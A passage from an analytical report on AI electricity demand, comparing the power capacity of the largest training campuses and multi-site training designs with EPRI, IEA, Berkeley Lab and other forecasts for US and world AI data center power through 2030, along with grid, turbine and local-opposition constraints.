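At least three Stargate sites will generate power from gas on site to avoid long waits for a grid connection. In Saline Township, Michigan, by contrast, the utility DTE Energy will supply all the power for a 1.4 GW campus. Plans can still change after construction starts. OpenAI planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW but moved that capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 MW project. Lordstown, Ohio, has banned future data centers, and Saline Township residents are fighting the campus there.

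### Could one run use 4 GW?

No single site now operating or under construction in Epoch's data reaches 4 GW. Fairwater Wisconsin comes closest, at 2.7 GW of facility power in 2028. From there, the power of the largest site would have to grow by 27% a year to reach 4 GW at the start of 2030, far slower than its recent growth. If it grew 1.5-fold a year, the slower rate that Epoch fitted to the planned sites, it would reach about 5.3 GW by then.

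A builder also has time to start such a campus. The sites in Epoch's November 2025 data took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to 1 GW, and Colossus 2 then took about 16 months. Money is a larger commitment, since a 4 GW campus would cost about $120 billion at Epoch's typical figure of $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power.

The rest of the forecast range is much harder to fit on one campus. For one site to supply the central forecast of 9.5 GW, the capacity of the largest site would have to more than double each year after Fairwater Wisconsin is complete. To reach 16 GW, it would have to roughly triple each year. Epoch's 2024 report *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* reached a similar result by estimating that, by 2030, one campus could supply 1 to 5 GW for a training run and a network of sites across the United States could supply 2 to 45 GW. By those estimates,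 one campus could power a run at the low end of the current forecast, but developers would have to split a 9.5 GW run between sites.

Microsoft's Fairwater site near Atlanta connects directly to the one in Wisconsin, where the company intends to train its next generation of models (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Microsoft's newest AI superfactory opens at sprawling Fayetteville campus*, 2025). The sites are about 700 miles apart, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Microsoft spread the network across regions to secure enough power. When the Wisconsin site is complete in mid-2028, the two sites will have about 3.5 GW of facility power, while the forecast for the largest training run at that date is about 1 to 3 GW. If Microsoft used both sites for one model, it could keep pace with the forecast for some time without building a record-size campus.

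A longer chain of sites could power a larger training run. In October 2025 Epoch AI described a design for a 10 GW run across about a dozen sites, thousands of kilometers apart. Each would need about 0.8 GW on average, roughly what Prometheus has now. The design avoids having to find 10 GW in one place, but it does little to reduce the main expense, since 10 GW of data centers would still cost about $300 billion at Epoch's typical rate, before any spending on the network.

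The network has to carry updates for the whole model at every training step. For example, the updates for a model with 10 trillion parameters, at 16 bits each, total 160 terabits, so a site that had to send them within 10 seconds would need a connection of at least 16 terabits per second. That is a lot of capacity, but dedicated fiber could provide it, and compressing the updates or exchanging them less often would reduce the requirement. Distance adds little delay, because light crosses 5,000 km of fiber in about 25 milliseconds. Reliability is a bigger problem, because one slow or broken site holds up the other eleven. This is one reason Epoch expects developers to build multi-gigawatt campuses before they turn to decentralized training, though Microsoft is doing both at once.

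Ownership further limits where such a run could take place. A 9.5 GW run would need about as much power as all seven Stargate sites together, so OpenAI would have to stop serving customers and running experiments there while the run lasted. By 2030, OpenAI may have several times that capacity. Even then, the forecast's central value assumes that a developer will devote a very large amount of its computing to one model, though final training runs now take a small share of research spending.

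### Faster forecasts

Some forecasters expected large training runs much sooner. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that training one frontier model would require networked clusters drawing about 5 GW by 2027. That July, it moved the 5 GW figure to 2028 and lowered its 2027 figure to 2 GW. On the EPRI path, the largest run at the end of 2027 would need at most 2 GW.

Anthropic's access to computing has grown enough that supply no longer makes the first forecast absurd. Outside Colossus 2, the sites where Epoch lists Anthropic as a user add up to about 2.8 GW of facility power in late 2026. Including all of Colossus 2, which Anthropic shares, would bring the total to 4.5 GW. The 2 GW figure is easier to believe than 5 GW, because a 5 GW run in 2027 would need more power than all these sites combined, and they also serve Anthropic's customers.

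Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, projected even faster growth in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected the largest training cluster to need about 1 GW in 2026, 10 GW in 2028 and 100 GW in 2030. New Carlisle passed 1 GW in March 2026, which is consistent with his 2026 projection if a whole campus counts as a cluster. Reaching 10 GW would require a site almost four times the size of Fairwater Wisconsin, or a network that combined several companies' largest campuses. Even if the largest site's facility power kept doubling every 10 months, it would be about 5.6 GW in May 2028 and a little over 20 GW at the start of 2030.

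## Total AI power demand and outside energy forecasts

The largest training run is only part of the demand that utilities and grid operators have to plan for. In *Scaling Intelligence*, EPRI estimates that all U.S. AI data centers had about 5 GW of power capacity in 2025 and could have more than 50 GW by 2030. If five companies each built a 4 GW training cluster, those clusters would take up 20 GW of that total.

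### From 10 to 100 gigawatts

The US figures are half of a worldwide estimate that rises from 10 GW to more than 100 GW. The 10 GW figure is based on electricity use in 2024, when servers with AI chips used about 15% of the 415 TWh that the world's data centers consumed. That is an average draw of 7 GW, or 10 GW of capacity at a 70% load factor. RAND, a US research organization, separately estimated 10.7 GW at the beginning of 2025. Epoch's count of Nvidia and Google chips gives about 6 GW in mid-2024 and, if the trend continued, around 9 GW in 2025.

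EPRI then projects the total in four ways.

| Method | Assumed annual growth | World, 2030 | US, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed AI chips | 64% in total capacity | 120 GW | 60 GW |
| AI chip production | 70% in total capacity | 140 GW | 70 GW |
| Hyperscaler spending at its 2025 pace | 40% in spending | 100 GW | 50 GW |
| Hyperscaler spending as Bloomberg Intelligence forecasts it | 5% in spending | 60 GW | 30 GW |

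The 64% rate comes from Nvidia's installed computing capacity, which grew 2.3-fold a year. Dividing that by a 1.4-fold annual gain in efficiency gives 1.64-fold annual growth in power. The 70% rate is the middle of a range of 30% to 100% that Epoch estimated in 2024 for growth in chip production. It describes how many chips factories could make, regardless of demand. RAND used the same 70% rate in its 2025 projection of AI capacity worldwide, so that projection is not independent of Epoch's estimate.

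For the spending methods, EPRI estimates that the $371 billion hyperscalers planned to invest in 2025 could pay for about 10 GW of new capacity. It assumes that a dollar will keep buying about the same amount of power, because chips improve at similar rates per watt and per dollar. The 40% and 5% rates therefore apply to the capacity added each year. If total capacity grew 40% a year instead, it would reach only 54 GW. Adding 10 GW in 2025 and increasing the annual additions by 40% a year through 2029 gives about 119 GW, so the published 100 GW leaves some room for delays and for replacing old chips.

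Spending has already overtaken the slowest of these projections. Bloomberg Intelligence expected AI investment to reach $525 billion in 2032. *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), from the International Energy Agency (IEA), reports that the hyperscalers and newer companies that rent out AI chips have announced $715 billion in spending for 2026, 75% more than in 2025. Some of that money will go to things other than AI data centers, but probably not enough to make a forecast of 5% growth accurate.

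### The American half

EPRI's 50% share for the United States is a round number between conflicting indicators. The IEA estimated that the country used 45% of all data center electricity, and its share of AI is probably higher because most leading developers are American. Pilz and colleagues found 75% of AI supercomputer performance in the United States, but their dataset covers only a small part of the world's capacity, and EPRI warns that its coverage of China may be especially thin. *The Compute Coalition* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026) also gives the United States almost three-quarters as of May 2025, but it cites Epoch's page on the same supercomputer data, so it may not be separate evidence.

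Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, but they also run data centers abroad, so ownership is an imperfect guide to location. Other regions are planning large projects, including almost 10 GW in the Middle East. A 50% US share looks somewhat low for today and more plausible for 2030. If the share were 75%, 100 GW worldwide would mean 75 GW in the United States.

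### A higher starting point

At 64% annual growth, 10 GW at the start of 2025 would become about 16 GW a year later. In January 2026, however, Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI chips needed about 30 GW. It multiplied the number of chips that five major manufacturers had sold by each chip's rated power, then by 2.5 for overhead.

Two features of this method raise the result. The earlier chip count used an overhead multiplier of 2.14 instead of 2.5. The new estimate also includes chips that were still in transit or awaiting installation. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025 but that only 16 million were running, assuming a lag of one quarter. Removing both effects gives:

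30 GW × (16 ÷ 20) × (2.14 ÷ 2.5) = 20.5 GW

By this calculation, about 9.5 GW of the 13.6 GW gap comes from differences in method, and the other 4 GW comes from growth. This probably slightly overstates the effect of method, because the chips still awaiting installation are the newest and need less power for the same amount of computing.

The split is more even when the calculation starts from growth. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that global AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, compared with the 2.3-fold growth that EPRI assumed. Dividing 3.3 by the same efficiency gain of 1.4 gives 2.36-fold power growth, which would have raised 10 GW to about 24 GW. Faster growth would then explain 7 GW, or half the gap. A reasonable estimate attributes a third to half of the gap to growth and the rest to method.

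The IEA's newer data suggest that 10 GW was also a narrow measure. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) gives the IEA's estimate for AI-focused data centers as 155 TWh in 2025, 50% more than the year before. That implies about 103 TWh in 2024, well above the 62 TWh behind EPRI's starting point. The newer category covers whole facilities built around AI chips, while the older one covered only the AI servers' share of electricity use.

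The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that the chips in Epoch's sales data needed "over 10 gigawatts", which is easy to confuse with EPRI's figure of 10 GW. The Decoder's figure appears to cover the chips alone, because dividing 30 GW by the 2.5 multiplier gives 12 GW.

In July 2026, Ostrovsky wrote that US AI data centers could need 100 GW by 2030 if the trend continues, twice the white paper's headline figure. The higher starting point is enough to explain the increase. If the United States has half of the 30 GW worldwide total, its 15 GW would reach 100 GW in four years by growing 61% a year, close to the 64% that EPRI used. Ostrovsky also describes data center power as roughly doubling every year, but at that pace 15 GW would become 240 GW. Under the older accounting, which starts from 20.5 GW worldwide, the same US share growing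 64% a year would reach about 74 GW. Much of the apparent doubling therefore comes from a change in what Epoch counts.

### Outside forecasts on one scale

Energy agencies usually forecast electricity use over a year, while Epoch forecasts capacity. At a load factor of 70%, the white paper's US total converts as follows:

50 GW × 0.70 × 8,760 hours = about 307 TWh a year

EPRI published a separate forecast in February 2026 that covers all US data centers, not just those for AI. Its *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* projects that they will use 9% to 17% of the country's electricity by 2030, up from 4–5% today. EPRI built its three scenarios from lists of projects. The low scenario includes most sites under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning. The medium scenario, at 13%, includes all sites under construction, three-quarters of those in advanced planning and a tenth of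 those in early planning. The high scenario includes all sites under construction or in advanced planning and 30% of those in early planning.

The same scenarios have appeared in several units. *Powering Intelligence* (Blanford, Wilson and colleagues) gives 56 to 132 GW of IT capacity, while slides from EPRI (2026) give 45 to 94 GW. The slide figures are close to the average draw that the annual totals imply, so comparing the 94 GW with Epoch's 100 GW would mean comparing an average with a peak.

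Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory forecast in December 2024 that all US data centers would use 6.7% to 12% of the country's electricity in 2028. EPRI converts this to 45–90 GW of capacity in one place and 74–132 GW in another. Different load factors (average power use as a share of capacity) could explain most of the difference, since a data center with a 50% load factor needs 60% more capacity than one with an 80% load factor to use the same energy.

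Anthropic expected the US AI sector alone to need at least 50 GW by 2028, two years earlier than the white paper projected. The table uses a 70% load factor to convert all the forecasts except Berkeley Lab's.

| Forecast | Covers | Published as | Energy per year | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White paper, 2025 | AI, US, 2030 | Capacity | 307 TWh | 50 GW |
| Ostrovsky, 2026 | AI, US, 2030 | Capacity | 613 TWh | 100 GW |
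| Anthropic | AI, US, 2028 | Capacity | At least 307 TWh | At least 50 GW |
| IEA, 2026 | AI-focused, world, 2030 | Energy | 465 TWh | 76 GW |
| IEA, 2026 | All data centers, world, 2030 | Energy | 950 TWh | 155 GW |
| EPRI, February 2026 | All data centers, US, 2030 | Energy | 380–790 TWh | 62–129 GW |
| Berkeley Lab, 2024 | All data centers, US, 2028 | Energy | 6.7–12% of US electricity | 45–90 or 74–132 GW |

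The white paper's 50 GW is well within EPRI's newer range. EPRI estimates that AI accounts for 15–25% of data center electricity today, and the rest comes to roughly 130–160 TWh. If non-AI use stayed flat, 50 GW of AI capacity would bring the total to about 450 TWh, between EPRI's low and medium scenarios. Ostrovsky's 100 GW would bring it to around 760 TWh, near the top of the high scenario, in which developers finish every site now under construction or in advanced planning.

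The IEA's forecast is much lower. It expects AI-focused data centers to triple their electricity use by 2030, but 100 GW in the United States alone would still use more electricity than the IEA expects these data centers to use worldwide. If half of that worldwide use were in the United States, the country would have about 38 GW. Our World in Data notes that some critics consider the IEA among the most conservative forecasters of AI demand. The US government's long-term outlook shows even slower growth. According to GreentechLead's *U.S. Energy Outlook 2026*, data center servers could use 818 TWh in 2050 if demand is high, only slightly more than all data centers would use in 2030 under EPRI's high scenario.

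### Do demand forecasts run too high?

Developers can ask several utilities for a connection before choosing a site, so the same project may appear in more than one queue. The queue for large loads in Texas grew from 63 GW in December 2024, about three-quarters of it data centers, to more than 230 GW in January 2026. The state's record peak demand is 85 GW. The IEA concludes that project pipelines alone do not reliably indicate future demand and adds that data centers often request a larger connection than they need at first.

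Utilities may be making this mistake in their own plans. Grid Strategies' *National Load Growth Report 2025* found that utilities expected peak demand to rise by 166 GW in five years, up from 24 GW in forecasts made three years earlier. Data centers account for about 55% of the increase, or roughly 91 GW.

Chip supply limits how much of the planned AI data center capacity can be built. AI chips need large amounts of specialized memory, and the IEA cites analysts who expect memory production to support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027. With cooling, those servers would need 30 to 35 GW. If global AI power capacity grew 64% a year from 30 GW, it would increase by about 19 GW in 2026 and 31 GW in 2027, which the memory supply could just support. In 2028 it would increase by over 50 GW, so memory makers would need to expand output by at least half that year.

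In *Understanding AI Energy Use*, Koomey and Masanet, two veteran researchers on computing and energy, cite efficiency as their main reason for doubting projections of AI power demand. They recount that data centers roughly doubled their electricity use between 2000 and 2005, and that the industry responded by focusing on efficiency. Growth then slowed, and electricity use rose little from 2010 to 2018. They also argue that AI may not become ubiquitous and that whether larger models make economic sense will depend on how much customers are willing to pay. They recommend caution about all projections, including modest ones, and prefer a range of scenarios to a single forecast.

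This history is a good reason not to extend a growth rate far into the future, but it doesn't show that the 2030 forecasts are too high. Most of the capacity for the next few years depends on existing sites and chip orders. Koomey and Masanet themselves say that demand for AI is currently rising faster than efficiency. Berkeley Lab's forecast avoids counting duplicate requests because it starts from projected equipment shipments. Blanford and colleagues find it roughly consistent with EPRI's project-based range through 2028.

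Recent forecasts have more often been too low than too high. S&P Global (2024) reported that EPRI then expected data centers to use between 4.6% and 9.1% of US electricity in 2030. EPRI's new range starts at about 9%. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that data center electricity use grew 17% that year, while overall electricity demand grew 3%. The IEA had projected about that much data center growth, so its cautious projections have not yet proved too low.

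The evidence for 2026 is better on construction than on electricity use. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports, based on satellite tracking, that the capacity of specialized AI data centers more than tripled in 18 months, a rate of at least 2.1-fold a year. That is faster than EPRI's 64%, although electricity use at AI-focused sites rose only 50% in 2025. New sites take time to fill with working servers, so energy use should lag behind capacity. Even for past years, estimates of energy use differ widely. The Energy Institute, using data from S&P Global, puts data centers' consumption in 2025 at 788 TWh, about 60% above the IEA's figure. Cryptocurrency mining explains up to two-thirds of the difference.

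### Can the country supply the power?

Epoch AI argued in a December 2025 newsletter, *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Ostrovsky makes the same case, starting from the low cost of energy compared with hardware. The IEA puts the cost of an advanced AI data center, including its computers, at $40–50 billion per gigawatt, or $8–10 billion a year over five years. A 1 GW site with a 70% load factor uses 6.1 TWh a year, which would cost $0.9–1.2 billion at 15 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the range of real US prices since 2000. Paying twice the usual price for electricity would therefore raise a developer's total costs by only about a tenth.

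The Carnegie Endowment estimates that opening a 100 MW data center in the United States a year late would cost its owner more than $500 million over the data center's life. At that rate, a year's delay to a gigawatt data center would cost four to five times its annual electricity bill, so developers have a strong reason to buy generators instead of waiting for the grid. xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140 MW data center online in 122 days. Ostrovsky also expects solar power to be important, although today's batteries discharge after a few hours.

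A third source of supply is the existing grid, which operators size to meet a few hours of extreme demand. If data centers reduced their load during those hours, cutting their annual consumption by 0.25%, the United States could accommodate 76 GW of them. For a site at full load, that cut equals shutting down for about 22 hours a year. Ostrovsky acknowledges that data centers would already do this if it were easy. EPRI is running trials of flexible data centers with more than 60 companies, but even a flexible new site needs local lines and substations.

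Even well-funded buyers also face long waits for equipment and grid connections. Gas turbine orders rose 70% in 2025, and the IEA reports that deliveries can take around five years. Grid connections take five to ten years in many places. For transformers, the IEA gives an average wait of two to three years, while NYU DRI's commentary *Power Is the First AI Policy* gives four to five.

On-site gas plants avoid the queue for a grid connection but compete for the same turbines. The IEA calculates that a site relying on them needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand, to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in load. Only about a fifth of such projects in the United States have started clearing land or building. The IEA expects on-site gas to power 15–27 GW of data centers worldwide by 2030, mostly in the United States. That would be a large share of a 50 GW total but at most about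 a quarter of a 100 GW total, and the grid would have to supply most of the rest.

The grid is already short of capacity in some regions. Works in Progress reports that in 2025 PJM, which runs the grid across much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, could not buy enough future generating capacity to meet projected demand. In the first quarter of 2026, wholesale electricity prices in those states were 76% higher than a year earlier, and an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centers. Some industry observers blame the increase more on PJM's demand forecasts than on actual demand. Prices rose much less in Texas, which relies less on forecasts to set them.

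Higher bills add to local opposition, which developers can't always overcome by paying more. In the second quarter of 2025, opponents blocked or delayed 20 US projects worth $98 billion. NYU DRI reports that nearly half of the 12 GW of US data center capacity planned for 2026 faced delays or cancellation, and that the utility AEP Ohio had paused all new data center connections.

These obstacles weaken Epoch's argument most for the next few years, when the supply of turbines and grid connections is largely fixed. So far they have not stopped the largest campuses, which have run months rather than years late. But the developers of those campuses were among the first to secure power, and reaching a total of 50 or 100 GW also depends on many smaller projects that have not yet secured it.
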